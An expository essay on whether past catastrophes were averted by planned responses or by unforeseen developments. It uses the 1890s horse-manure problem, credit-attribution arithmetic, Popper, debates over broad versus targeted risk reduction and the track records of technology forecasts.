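# Whether catastrophes are averted by planned responses or by unanticipated developments

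## What it means for a catastrophe to be averted by plan or by surprise

Many of the disasters that people have feared did not happen, and those who study risk disagree about why. Sometimes people foresaw a danger and acted to reduce it, as governments did when they signed the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. At other times the danger shrank because of something nobody had done for that purpose, such as an invention developed for profit. Most real cases involve some of both, which makes it hard to divide the credit. How the credit is divided matters because people use past cases to decide what to do about present dangers. If planning averted most past disasters, that is a reason to plan early, but if lucky inventions averted many of them, that might be a reason to worry less, or to fund science in the hope of more such inventions.

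### Sizes of catastrophe

A catastrophe is an event that does very great harm to a large number of people, and a global catastrophe does that harm across much of the world. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy defines a global catastrophic risk more specifically, as anything bad enough to worsen humanity's very long-term path, from a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards to extinction. It notes that others in the field use the phrase only for events that kill a substantial fraction of the world's population but leave survivors. That narrower usage is easier to apply because it depends on a death toll rather than a guess about the distant future.

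Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A conventional world war is global but endurable, because humanity could eventually rebuild, while a genocide that destroys a whole people is terminal but local. An existential risk is both global and terminal. A disaster that people survived would also qualify if it permanently destroyed most of humanity's potential. Bostrom called relatively sudden disasters that wipe out intelligent life, by accident or by design, "bangs". A sudden extinction risk is the risk of such a disaster, which could leave no survivors to learn from it.

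### Plans, surprises and general capacity

A planned response is action people take to reduce a danger they have foreseen or noticed. An unanticipated development is an event, discovery or social change that lowers a risk, but that the people worried about the risk neither foresaw nor brought about for that purpose. General capacity is the wealth, science, trust and working institutions that help against many dangers without being aimed at any particular one.

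Suppose a town lies on a river that is likely to flood. If engineers warn the council and the council builds a levee, that is a planned response. If a mining company upstream diverts the river for its own reasons, that is an unanticipated development. If the flood comes anyway, but good roads and a competent fire brigade get most people out, the town has relied on general capacity. Funding the levee is a targeted effort, while funding the roads and the fire brigade is a broad one.

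The levee also takes time to build. Lead time is the interval between the first usable warning of a danger and the point after which nobody can stop it. A council with two years of lead time effectively has no plan if its levee takes six years to build.

General capacity is hard to classify as either plan or surprise. A rich country with good laboratories will probably produce both better plans and more of the inventions that turn out to help by accident. Two people who agree on every event will still write very different histories if one counts general capacity as planning and the other counts it as surprise.

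Arguments about particular cases also tend not to separate whether anyone foresaw the danger, whether anyone foresaw the remedy, and whether the people who produced the remedy aimed it at the danger. The answers can differ within a single case. Chemists who screen ten thousand compounds against a disease know the danger and are aiming at it, but they cannot say in advance which compound will work. If a city lays clean water mains to fight fires and so escapes a cholera outbreak nobody expected, it neither foresaw the danger nor aimed the remedy at it.

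The chemists' discovery does not count against planning, even though they could not foresee which compound would work. When they set up the search, they had reason to hope that one would. A remedy can be unforeseen in its details and still expected in general, and somebody who relies on the general expectation is not simply trusting to luck. But the expectation has to be one that could fail. "One of these compounds will work within ten years" can turn out false, whereas "something will turn up" has no date and no content, so finding a remedy would not show that it was a sound expectation.

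### Horse manure in the 1890s

Horse manure is the stock example of a problem solved by a surprise. Joel Tarr's 1971 *American Heritage* essay, *Urban Pollution*, reports that sanitary experts estimated a city horse's output at fifteen to thirty pounds a day. Health officials in Rochester, New York, calculated in 1900 that the city's fifteen thousand horses produced enough manure in a year to cover an acre to a height of 175 feet. New York and Brooklyn had at least 150,000 horses in 1880, and *From Horse Power to Horsepower* (Morris, 2007) estimates that they produced three to four million pounds a day. Flies bred in the manure and spread typhoid and infant diarrhoea.

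The familiar account of the despair seems to start with *The Great Horse-Manure Crisis of 1894* (2004), which the historian Stephen Davies wrote for the Foundation for Economic Education, a libertarian think tank. In his telling, a writer in The Times of London estimated in 1894 that nine feet of manure would cover every street in the city within fifty years. Four years later, the first international planning conference met in New York, saw no solution, and broke up after three days instead of ten. Davies names neither the writer nor the issue of the paper. Morris's 2007 retelling attributes the estimate to the newspaper itself and gives 1950 as the predicted date.

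Nobody has traced the prediction to a source. The Times disowned it in 2018. An article it ran on June 8, 1894 complained about dust and mud in the streets but forecast no crisis. The Attic of Gallimaufry's *Crisis of 1894* (2020), a page on a personal website, reports a search that found no mention of the panic before Davies's essay.

It is less clear whether the conference took place. Jefferson (2024), in *#8*, an issue of a newsletter about London, says there is no evidence of the abandoned meeting and that it would predate the first recorded planning conferences by several years. Campbell, in *Urban Planning 540*, a university course timeline, dates the first National Conference on City Planning to 1909, in Washington. But The Attic of Gallimaufry says a planning meeting apparently took place around 1898, and CityLab's *A Brief History of the Birth of Urban Planning* (2012) places one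 in New York that year. So there may well have been a meeting, but the claim that delegates gave up over manure has no known source.

Better street sweeping, as well as the car, cleaned the streets. Robin Nagle, an anthropologist who studies New York's sanitation workers, told Collectors Weekly that the city had a street-cleaning department from 1881 but that it first worked properly in 1895. Photographs of the same street corners in 1893 and 1895 show the difference, with muck shin-high or knee-high in the earlier ones. Morris credits the change to Colonel George Waring, who professionalised the sweepers and whose reforms other cities copied.

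Electric streetcars arrived at the same time. According to figures that Scientific American printed in June 1899, horses pulled every street railway car in New York at the start of 1893 but accounted for only 33.7 percent of streetcar mileage by the latest report. Americans bought 4,192 automobiles in 1900. Traffic counts in New York first showed more automobiles than horses in 1912, and horses continued to haul freight into the 1920s.

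Based on this kind of chronology, Nautilus' *Did Cars Save Our Cities From Horses?* (2013), which draws on three historians of cities and cars, calls the usual story wrong. That goes a little too far. Sweepers removed manure but didn't reduce the amount horses produced, and by the end of the century stable owners had to pay to get rid of manure that farmers had once bought. Chicago was still carting away nearly ten thousand dead horses in 1912. Cars and motor trucks did end the problem, though a public service and another machine had each already reduced it considerably.

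The three questions can be applied to the car, and whether it counts as unanticipated depends on the year in which one asks. People had noticed the danger, and by the 1900s many had foreseen the remedy as well. Tarr's essay in American Heritage quotes several writers from the 1900s who wanted the "horseless carriage" because it would clean the streets, and one who doubted that a horse-loving nation would ever adopt it. Someone worried about manure in 1872 could see that steam had replaced the horse on long journeys and guess that some engine would one day do so in town, but could not say which engine or when.

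The people who built and bought these machines mostly wanted speed and low cost. Electric traction in New York cost 10.06 cents a mile against 17.89 for horses, which was reason enough to switch even for someone unconcerned about flies. Still, Tarr lists concern for sanitation among the pressures that led people to look for alternatives to the horse, and the US Commissioner of Labor was making the health case for electric streetcars in 1892. The car sold at a time when people wanted the manure problem ended, though it was not built for that purpose. Davies concludes that people left to themselves solved the problem and that planners would have done worse, which fits the cost figures fairly well but does not fit the sweepers at all.

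### Why "mainly" needs a counterfactual

The claim that the car "mainly" solved the problem rests on a counterfactual about what would have happened without cars. We can observe only what happened with every factor present. Any account of what would have happened without one of them has to come from a model, a comparison with a place where that factor was absent, or a guess.

Dividing the credit is hard even with perfect knowledge of those other worlds. In a hypothetical case, a government plans a vaccination campaign against a deadly disease, but the vaccine spoils in the heat. Meanwhile, a drinks company develops a cheap refrigerator for reasons unrelated to the disease. Suppose the risk of a catastrophic epidemic is as follows.

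| | Without the refrigerator | With the refrigerator |
|---|---|---|
| Without the campaign | 80% | 70% |
| With the campaign | 60% | 5% |

Together, the plan and the surprise cut the risk from 80% to 5%, a reduction of 75 percentage points. Without the plan, the risk would be 70%, so the plan seems to account for 65 points of the reduction. Without the surprise, the risk would be 60%, so the surprise seems to account for 55. These contributions add up to 120 points, which is more than the total reduction.

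The arithmetic is correct. The campaign alone accounts for 20 points of the reduction and the refrigerator alone for 10. The remaining 45 require both, because they depend on vaccine kept in cold storage. Removing either factor eliminates all 45, so the removal test counts them twice. The health minister and the drinks company can therefore each truthfully claim that most of the reduction would not have happened without them.

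One way to make the shares add up is to introduce the factors one at a time, in both orders, and average the results. If the plan comes first, it takes off 20 points and the surprise then takes off 55. If the surprise comes first, it takes off 10 and the plan then takes off 65. The plan's average is 42.5 and the surprise's is 32.5, which sum to 75. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. With two factors, it splits the shared 45 points equally. The equal split is a convention about fairness that no further fact about the epidemic would confirm or refute.

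"Mainly the plan" is true in this case by a modest margin, but it is not much use to a minister deciding whether to cancel the campaign. For that decision she needs the 65. To decide whether she can stop hoping for a refrigerator, she needs to know the 60 percent risk that remains with the campaign alone.

Factors can also substitute for each other. Suppose either the plan or the surprise alone would have cut the risk from 80 to 5. Removing just one of them would then change nothing, so neither gets any credit under the removal test for the 75-point reduction. The electric streetcar and the motor bus may be a similar case, since either could have taken passengers off horse-drawn cars.

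A catastrophe can also be avoided by luck. The hypothetical epidemic fails to arrive one time in five even with neither a planned response nor an unanticipated development. A government whose response was useless could then cite the healthy population as evidence that it had worked.

### When nothing happens

The preparedness paradox is the tendency of successful prevention to make a danger look as if it had never been real. If a campaign prevents an epidemic, people may ask a few years later why the country spent so much on a disease that hardly anyone caught. If the government cuts the programme as a result, the danger can return.

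The preparedness paradox is a good reason not to treat safety as proof of a false alarm, but it does not show that a precaution prevented a disaster. Before the first atomic test in 1945, Bostrom recounts, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists later established that it could not. Bostrom still calls this an existential risk because, given what was known at the time, there was some probability of disaster, and people have to act on the knowledge they have. But nobody averted a catastrophe, since none was possible. The outcome is the same whether people prevented a danger, it went away by itself or it was physically impossible. An official who answers every critic with the preparedness paradox could therefore defend any precaution, even a worthless one. Telling these cases apart takes evidence of why no disaster happened. Near misses, incidents that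 could have led to catastrophe but did not, are one possible source.

The manure story has been distorted in the opposite way. Retellings describe greater despair than anything in the surviving record, which makes the car's arrival look more miraculous.

Warning events, which are smaller harms or visible failures that make a larger danger credible, work against the paradox. According to American Heritage, American cities cleaned their streets most seriously when an epidemic had frightened people. Boston invited farmers to take street manure for free during the yellow fever season of 1795, and New York scrubbed its cobblestones when cholera threatened in 1832. Between epidemics, the authorities mostly put up with the filth. Many doctors wrongly blamed these diseases on rotting matter in the air, so people acted on the warning before anyone properly understood the danger.

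Some very large dangers also occur in smaller forms. Bostrom gives the example of meteors, whose smaller impacts help researchers estimate the odds of an impact that would destroy humanity, but he adds that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent. Open Philanthropy judged that for every global risk its staff knew of, with the possible exception of advanced AI, extinction is much less likely than a catastrophe that leaves survivors. If that is right, a lesser disaster is more likely to come first and serve as a warning to the survivors.

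## General arguments for relying on developments nobody planned

Nobody in 1872 could have predicted which engine would replace horses in cities, or when. Some writers argue from cases like this that the future is so hard to foresee that people waste most of the effort they put into preparing for particular distant dangers. They think people would do better to make the world richer, wiser or more peaceful and leave later generations to handle whatever arises. Whether they are right depends on how little people can foresee, and on whether there is any reason to expect the surprises to be good.

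### Popper on predicting history

Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, argued that our ignorance of the future is very deep. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued against historicism, his term for the belief that scientific laws of history reveal what must happen next. Marxism was his main example. In the preface, quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he claimed to have refuted historicism "for strictly logical reasons". His argument has three steps.

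1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mainly on step 2. Anyone who can predict a discovery in full detail has already made it. For example, a person who could have written down in 1850 how a transistor works would have invented it then.

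Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this makes step 2 true by definition. If "future knowledge" just means things that people don't know yet, then nobody knows them now, but it doesn't follow that any such knowledge will exist. A professor might warn his class that they cannot know the right answers to the questions they don't know the answers to, and this would be true even if everyone got full marks.

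The objection seems right, but it matters little outside philosophy. Discoveries have surprised people for centuries, and even the critic in Mises Wire would bet that they will continue to do so. Popper's claim therefore still holds as a generalisation from experience. No one can list all future inventions, so any list of future remedies will be incomplete too.

This implies less than people sometimes suppose, because people who can't foresee everything can still foresee some things, and an outline is often easier to foresee than the details. Some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set. We can use forecasting records to measure how often such predictions come true, which logic alone can't settle.

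As a Mises Institute column explains, Popper also accepted conditional predictions of the form "if you want A, do B", because people can test them by doing B, and rejected only unconditional predictions that A will happen. Planners mostly need conditional predictions. An engineer doesn't need a theory of history to tell the council that, without a levee, the town will flood if the river rises four metres.

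### Advice for people in 1500 and 1800

Other writers make the case by asking what a well-meaning person in the past should have done. EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a reference page for the effective altruism movement, collects several examples. In 1973, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart asked whether Jeremy Bentham or Karl Marx could have foreseen the atom bomb or automation, and whether anyone in his own time could foresee the technology of the next century.

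The essayist Gwern Branwen imagines someone in England in 1500 who decides that preventing the end of humanity is the most important task. He spends his life researching the Devil and the Apocalypse, and achieves nothing. He could have helped a little by working, investing or making scientific discoveries, because growth in wealth and science eventually produced vaccines, rockets and the money to reduce such risks.

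Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, imagines an altruist in 1800, who would have known almost nothing of modern economics, biology, physics or game theory. An altruist who bet on the one concrete issue that would matter most centuries later would almost certainly have chosen wrongly, and Tomasik doubts that people today could do much better at predicting more than a few decades ahead. The altruist might have guessed correctly, however, that world peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and cooperative institutions would be important. Tomasik compares acting only on present knowledge to Socrates trying to work out whether the Higgs boson exists. Socrates could not have answered that question, but he could encourage people to think.

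In his philosophy dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) describes someone in 1500 who reads a novel featuring a telephone and sets out to help people in the future communicate over long distances as well as possible. It would make no sense for him to draft telephone designs. He would do better to become a teacher, or to fight political and religious threats to science, so that later generations could invent the telephone themselves.

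Beckstead adds that the story works only if later generations want rapid communication if it is possible at all, they are vastly better at producing it, and there is no very effective way to work on it directly in 1500. He introduced the example in a discussion of infinitely good outcomes, where he thought similar conditions plausibly held. They hold less well for catastrophes. Later generations will certainly want to avoid a disaster, and they will probably have better tools, but those tools can help only if the disaster hasn't already happened. The telephone had no such deadline. If it had come a century late, people would have written more letters in the meantime.

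Beckstead described reducing existential risk as potentially the most attractive way to shape the far future, although people often cite the telephone story in favour of broad efforts. One of his reasons was that preventing extinction helps even if we know very little about what the far future will be like. But for smaller changes to the course of history, such as those that followed from the life of Jesus or the drafting of the US Constitution, he thought it more promising to improve education, science, political systems and moral upbringing in general, because nobody could have said in advance which concrete step would have the good effect.

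Choosing a man who wastes his life on the Devil also makes the argument too easy, because the examples leave out people who picked the right target from those available at the time and could do a lot of good. In 1500 Italian ports already held ships in quarantine against plague. The officials who enforced it had the wrong theory of the disease, but the danger was real and quarantine could help. In 1800 British campaigners had been organising against the slave trade for more than a decade, and Parliament banned it in 1807. The slave trade was a concrete issue that still matters two centuries later.

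Branwen and Tomasik also disagree about what people should do instead. Branwen recommends economic growth and scientific discovery. Tomasik leaves technology and growth off his list of things that are good across most scenarios because he is unsure whether faster technology does more good than harm. Their disagreement suggests that ignorance about the future is not enough to determine which broad efforts to support.

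### Whether growth brings more remedies or more dangers

Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) argued about this in a long recorded conversation about existential risk. Holden Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied how to make a future artificial intelligence safe.

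Karnofsky thought that human living standards and control over the environment, after staying flat for most of history, rose steeply because people did good things without picturing where they were going. "The track record of visualizing where it's all going is really bad," he said, whereas the record of doing something good was really good. He was looking for opportunities like the steam engine, which somebody builds because it is good to have and which then changes civilisation in ways that were hard to foresee.

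Nobody in the conversation counted cases, and counting would not fix another flaw in the comparison, which applies different standards to the two records. A vision of the future counts as a failure if events turn out differently, while a good deed counts as a success if life improved afterwards, even if the deed had little to do with it. The steam engine is also an odd example of a good deed, since Karnofsky describes its builder as wanting a good engine and not especially trying to help anyone.

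Karnofsky still advised investigating the dangers one can list, while also doing things that are good in themselves. He thought the upward curve was unusual and poorly understood, and he counted stagnation among the global catastrophic risks. In the excerpts in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), he also calls existential risks a great opportunity for donors because work on them receives nowhere near enough funding. For a donor who knows little about the subject, he thought a small, reliable benefit was better than a wild guess.

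Karnofsky argued that growth helps because a richer world has more people with the time and money to notice and think about strange problems, and he gave GiveWell and MIRI as examples. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that the world had improved in this respect. He pointed to the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw early that nuclear weapons were possible and arranged for Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. Yudkowsky had the impression that a similar letter in 2014 would not reach Obama. Karnofsky disagreed and replied that this was one very specific pathway. Yudkowsky granted that wealth should help if nothing else changed, but he wanted evidence that it had helped.

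The larger disagreement was over whether growth also speeds up the dangers. Muehlhauser worried that it speeds up work on powerful AI more than work on making such AI safe. Many teams can build AI in parallel, so more money and people make that work go faster. He thought safety research has to proceed one step after another, so money helps it less. Yudkowsky shared this view, but according to MIRI's summary, both were much less sure whether growth was good or bad on balance than they were of their basic views about AI.

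Karnofsky replied that, for dangers in general, faster development might be safer. If more people work on protective technologies than on harmful ones, speeding everything up leaves less time "for the bad guys to get lucky". He accepted that this does not apply to someone who needs time to carry out a specific plan against a specific danger.

To illustrate what the disagreement depends on, suppose a new weapon becomes available twenty years before the defence against it, and each year in between carries a 2 percent chance of disaster. The table gives the total risk over the gap at that pace and under different kinds of acceleration.

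| | Years without a defence | Risk per year | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 20 | 2% | 33% |
| Everything twice as fast | 10 | 2% | 18% |
| Twice as fast, with twice as many attempts per year | 10 | 4% | 34% |
| Weapon speeds up more than the defence | 25 | 2% | 40% |

Karnofsky's argument fits the second row and Muehlhauser's fits the last. In the third row, faster development also gives more people the weapon each year, so halving the gap gains nothing. Karnofsky's premise that more people work on protection doesn't determine which row applies, because that depends on how fast each side moves and how much danger each year brings.

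Yudkowsky had a further reason to prefer a slower pace. As far as he could tell, money goes into prevention only after something large enough has gone wrong, and the research then takes years. If biotechnology develops slowly, he argued, the first serious accident with a home-made virus is more likely to be small, and it would alarm the public while leaving time to prepare before the next one. If it develops quickly, the first accident would be worse and the second would follow sooner. Karnofsky objected that he and others were already trying to build defences without any public outcry, but he found the argument interesting and promised to think about it.

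### Scarcity, prices and substitutes

Economists can offer a reason why remedies should turn up at all, which Karnofsky's curve cannot. The American economist Julian Simon argued that scarcity tends to correct itself. The Breakthrough Institute's *Seven Billion Solutions Strong*, an essay in defence of growth, describes the mechanism. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to use less of it, search for new supplies and develop substitutes.

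No one in this process has to worry about catastrophe. A mining company looks for copper when the price is high because it wants to sell copper. Nor does anyone have to know in advance whether a shortage will be solved by a new mine, better recycling or replacing copper wire with glass fibre. A general expectation of success is enough, as it is for chemists who screen compounds against a disease, and here that expectation rests on a chain of steps that one can check.

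Simon also thought that more people meant more solutions. The Breakthrough Institute essay traces this idea to William Petty, who wrote more than a century before Malthus that one was more likely to find an ingenious man among four million people than among four hundred. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb*, instead expected a growing population to use up resources and drive up their prices.

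In 1980 Ehrlich and Simon bet on the price of metals. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If a fixed basket of these metals cost more in 1990 than in 1980, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference. If it cost less, they would pay him. The population grew, the basket became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque.

The result depended a good deal on the dates. Metal prices were high in 1980, after a decade of inflation and oil shocks. A deep recession followed, and in 1985 the international cartel that had propped up tin prices collapsed. If the men had made the same bet in 2000, Ehrlich would have won, because rapid industrial growth in China pushed metal prices up over the next ten years.

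Even a bet with fairer dates would have been a poor test of Simon's mechanism. The mechanism begins with a rise in price, so copper might be expensive for a decade while companies are looking for more of it. Prices might also stay low for a decade only because factories were closing. Testing the mechanism would require following particular shortages to see whether the search produced a substitute, how long that took and what people went without in the meantime.

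The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon focused on the last step of Simon's chain, in which the search leads to a substitute. He argued that societies can need more ingenuity to solve their problems than they can supply, and he called this shortfall an ingenuity gap. The need grows as problems become more complicated and arrive faster. The supply depends on working markets, universities and governments, which scarcity can damage. When water or farmland runs short, powerful groups may fight to control what is left, weakening the institutions that might have organised a solution. High prices then give people a reason to search for a substitute, but they may lack the means to find one.

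Some dangers also do not cause any price to rise. The Breakthrough Institute essay concedes that this is true of the atmosphere and other places where people dump pollution, unless somebody owns them. The problem is worse for catastrophes that would leave nobody to trade with. In the 2014 conversation, as recorded by MIRI, Yudkowsky said that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, cannot pay out in most of the scenarios that matter for existential risk. An investor who correctly foresees the end of the world cannot collect, so profit, which motivates people to look for copper, gives them little reason to look for ways to prevent extinction.

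### The hiding hand

In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman described how ignorance could be useful to planners, an effect he called the hiding hand. People who plan a large project usually underestimate its difficulties, but they also underestimate their own ability to invent solutions. The two mistakes can offset each other when planners take on a project they would have refused had they foreseen the difficulties, and then invent ways to overcome them.

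His best-known example was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. The builders put it near large bamboo forests to supply its pulp. Soon after the mill opened, the bamboo flowered and died, as some species do at long intervals. The managers had to find bamboo elsewhere and look into other fast-growing plants, and the mill ended up with a wider range of supplies than anyone had planned.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large projects go wrong, tested the idea in 2016 by comparing forecast and actual costs and benefits for about 2,000 projects, including dams, railways, roads and power plants. If Hirschman was right, costs should usually exceed the forecast, but benefits should exceed it by more, because unexpected inventiveness would make up for unexpected trouble. This happened in only a minority of the projects. Costs ran over, and benefits on average fell short of the forecast. Hirschman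 had based the principle on a handful of projects he knew well.

Hirschman's defenders reply that he was describing how people solve problems along the way, which a comparison of forecast and actual figures can miss. That defence may hold for some of his stories, since the managers of the paper mill did solve their problem. But it doesn't justify a general expectation that inventiveness will cover the shortfall, and somebody facing a catastrophe would need to rely on that expectation. Delay also matters more in a catastrophe, since a vaccine that is ready after the epidemic has passed is not much use, while a railway that opens late and over budget still carries passengers.

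### Ord's reply, and where the next pound should go

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that examples from earlier centuries mislead people about the present. One of his two replies, as the EA Forum summarises them, is that most of the existential risk humanity now faces comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century. Branwen's Englishman had no such technologies to work on. The threats to humanity's survival in 1500 were natural events such as asteroid impacts, and he could have done nothing about them even if he had guessed correctly. People today can identify nuclear weapons and engineered diseases as threats, find out who is making them and press for controls. Targeted work should therefore achieve far more now than it could have then.

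This is a better reply to Branwen than to Smart, because it applies to dangers that somebody has already identified, and Smart was asking about the technology of the next century. A careful list of threats to humanity written in 1930 would probably have left out nuclear weapons, which were first built fifteen years later.

Ord also replies that broad efforts, such as education and economic development, receive tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted ones. He argues that people who disagree somewhat about the merits of the two approaches should therefore still favour targeted work.

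The reasoning depends on diminishing returns. If each doubling of spending on a cause buys the same additional safety, the value of one more pound is inversely proportional to what the cause already receives. If broad efforts receive 20,000 times as much as targeted ones, doubling the broad spending would have to buy 20,000 times as much safety as doubling the targeted spending for the next pound to do equal good in either place. Few people who prefer broad efforts would claim an advantage that large.

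The funding total, though, includes spending on things like schools and roads, which governments would pay for even if nobody had ever thought about catastrophe. Some efforts to improve general capacity are tiny. Yudkowsky divided his time between MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation with little money that he thought of as preparing people for unexpected emergencies of any kind. EA Forum also distinguishes a project's breadth, meaning how many routes it can work by, from its indirectness, meaning how many steps each route has. Promoting peace can reduce existential risk by many routes, each with many steps, while distributing bed nets protects people from mosquitoes by one short route. Other projects can have many short routes or a few long ones. So a donor who takes Ord's advice has to ask how neglected a particular project is, since that can't be judged from its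 category.

Ord's argument about money also does not settle how past disasters were averted. It is quite possible both that wealth, science and decent government averted most of them and that the next pound should go to targeted work, because the world already spends so much on the rest. Beckstead's talk *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013) described a choice between meeting specific pivotal challenges and improving humanity's capacity to meet many possible ones. He wrote in his dissertation that no one knew how good the indirect effects of ordinary good works are, or how far into the future they reach, and he called this a major gap in knowledge.

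### Good surprises and bad ones

Smart named two inventions that he thought Bentham and Marx could not have foreseen, and one was the atom bomb. Popper's argument applies equally to harmful inventions. If nobody can know future discoveries now, nobody can know future weapons, accidents and side effects either. Unpredictability alone therefore doesn't support optimism. It makes both disaster and rescue more uncertain, so a person who uses it to dismiss a forecast of disaster has to dismiss a forecast of rescue as well.

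An optimist needs a further reason to think that good surprises will outweigh bad ones. Simon's price mechanism is one, for goods that people buy and sell. Karnofsky's is that more people work on protection than on harm, which seems true of most technologies. Muehlhauser doubted that this was enough, because destruction is often easier. He points out that building a nuclear bomb is much easier than building a shield against one, and that making a synthetic virus is easier than stopping its spread (Muehlhauser and colleagues). Bostrom later developed a similar worry into the idea of a vulnerable world, in which some invention would by default ruin the civilisation that made it.

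Averages are also a poor guide to whether humanity will survive. Suppose the coming century produces ten new dangers, each able to end humanity, and each with a 95 percent chance that a remedy turns up in time. Even with that high rescue rate, the chance of surviving all ten is only about 60 percent if they are independent. With a 99 percent chance of a remedy each time, it rises to about 90 percent. Rising living standards since the Industrial Revolution are good evidence that unplanned developments have helped people on the whole, but they don't show whether the rescue rate is 95 percent or 99 percent.

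## How well forecasters saw major developments coming

Popper's argument implies that any list of future inventions will be incomplete, but not how incomplete. Old forecasts can help answer that, since anyone can now check them against what happened. Reviewers who have checked them report that between 3 and 100 percent of a forecaster's predictions came true. The range is wide partly because the reviewers chose different forecasters and scored them differently. Most reviewers also measured something that has little bearing on whether people foresee major developments.

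### Hit rate and coverage

Suppose a panel in 1950 published 100 forecasts for the year 2000, and 50 came true. The panel's hit rate, the share of its forecasts that came true, is 50 percent. A historian who has not seen the forecasts then lists the ten most important developments of those fifty years, and the panel had forecast only three of them. The panel's coverage, the share of major developments it had forecast, is 30 percent.

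A panel can raise its hit rate or its coverage without knowing anything more about the future. If it adds 50 safe forecasts, such as "people will still catch colds," its hit rate rises to 67 percent and its coverage stays at 30 percent. If it instead adds 900 wild guesses and ten come true, including four from the historian's list, its coverage rises to 70 percent and its hit rate falls to 6 percent, but no reader in 1950 could have picked out those four guesses.

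Testing the claim that people rarely anticipate major developments requires knowing what share of those developments were forecast. The claim could be right even if half of all forecasts come true, because the correct ones may concern minor developments. Yet published scorings nearly always report the share of forecasts that came true. Forecasts are easy to count, whereas someone has to judge which developments were major, and can only do so in hindsight.

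The share of major developments that were forecast also depends on whose forecasts count. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, so if one novelist's forecast is enough, nuclear weapons were anticipated thirty years ahead. The novel led no government to plan for them, although Leo Szilard read it shortly before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke tried a rougher test, asking whether a modern invention would have perplexed a brilliant inventor of the past, such as Leonardo da Vinci. Kevin Kelly, who describes the test on his blog, The Technium, made his own list for the following 45 years and decided that genetically modified crops would surprise no one, because they are only breeding by another means. The test is too generous to forecasters, since understanding an invention when shown it is much easier than predicting it.

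### What Roosevelt's experts left out in 1937

In 1937 the US National Resources Committee, a federal planning body, published *Technological Trends and National Policy*. The sociologist William Ogburn directed the 450,000-word study, according to Time's *Whither Technology?*. Inouye and Süsskind (1977), in *"Technological Trends and National Policy," 1937*, called it the first modern technology assessment.

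*A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper article of the time, lists thirteen inventions that the committee wanted planners to start work on at once: the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, artificial fibres, synthetic rubber, prefabricated houses, television, facsimile transmission, the automobile trailer, gasoline from coal, aircraft that could climb steeply, and "tray agriculture". Most became important. Ogburn's team also asked whether the cotton picker would send the South's surplus farm workers to northern and western cities, and whether air conditioning would bring factories to warmer regions. Both happened on a large scale after the war, though the machines were not the only cause.

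In *Surprise and Sociology in Multi-Disciplinary Sciences*, the physicist Charles Townes (1993), who shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser, criticized a 1937 report to President Roosevelt on the most important technical fields of the next 25 years. He didn't name the report, but its date and its advice on synthetic rubber and gasoline match the one discussed above. Townes concluded that the committee had "missed all the important new and most exciting things", including antibiotics, nuclear energy, jet aircraft, rockets, radar, the transistor, computers, the laser and genetic engineering.

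Townes was measuring coverage, but he chose his examples by looking for misses. One of them, genetic engineering, began in the 1970s, well after the 25 years had ended. If we drop it and add five of the committee's successes (television, plastics, synthetic rubber, air conditioning and the cotton picker), the committee foresaw 5 of 13 major developments, or 38 percent. Another judge would draw up a different list, and a lenient one might give the committee some credit for the computer, because the newspaper mentions mathematical calculation as a possible use of the photoelectric cell.

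Some of the omissions were avoidable. A more diligent committee could have read Alexander Fleming's work from about eight years earlier on penicillin, which became one of the century's most valuable medicines. Students at the California Institute of Technology were already building rockets, but their professor told them to keep quiet about it because science fiction had made the subject disreputable. Nuclear energy was harder to foresee. Ernest Rutherford, who knew the atom as well as anyone, had called the idea of getting power from it "moonshine", and nobody demonstrated fission, which led to the century's most dangerous weapon, until 1938.

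The committee also thought planners would usually have plenty of time. It studied 19 useful inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913 and found that they took about 50 years, on average, to become important: 24 from the first working model or patent to the first practical use, another 14 to commercial success, and another 12 to importance. By that average, fission would have become important in the late 1980s, but the United States dropped two atomic bombs less than seven years after fission was discovered.

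### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The best-known later attempt was *The Year 2000* (1967), in which Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel grade the forecasts.

*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes how eight experts from industry and universities independently rated a hundred forecasts on a five-point scale, from 1 ("Bingo") through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 passed.

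The highest marks went to cheap worldwide communication, "pervasive business use of computers", satellite broadcasts to home receivers, and lasers. The lowest went to human hibernation (which appeared twice), mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defence. Albright grouped the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80 percent of those in computers and communication were right. In each of the other eight fields, including health, defence, materials, transport and the environment, 50 percent or less were right.

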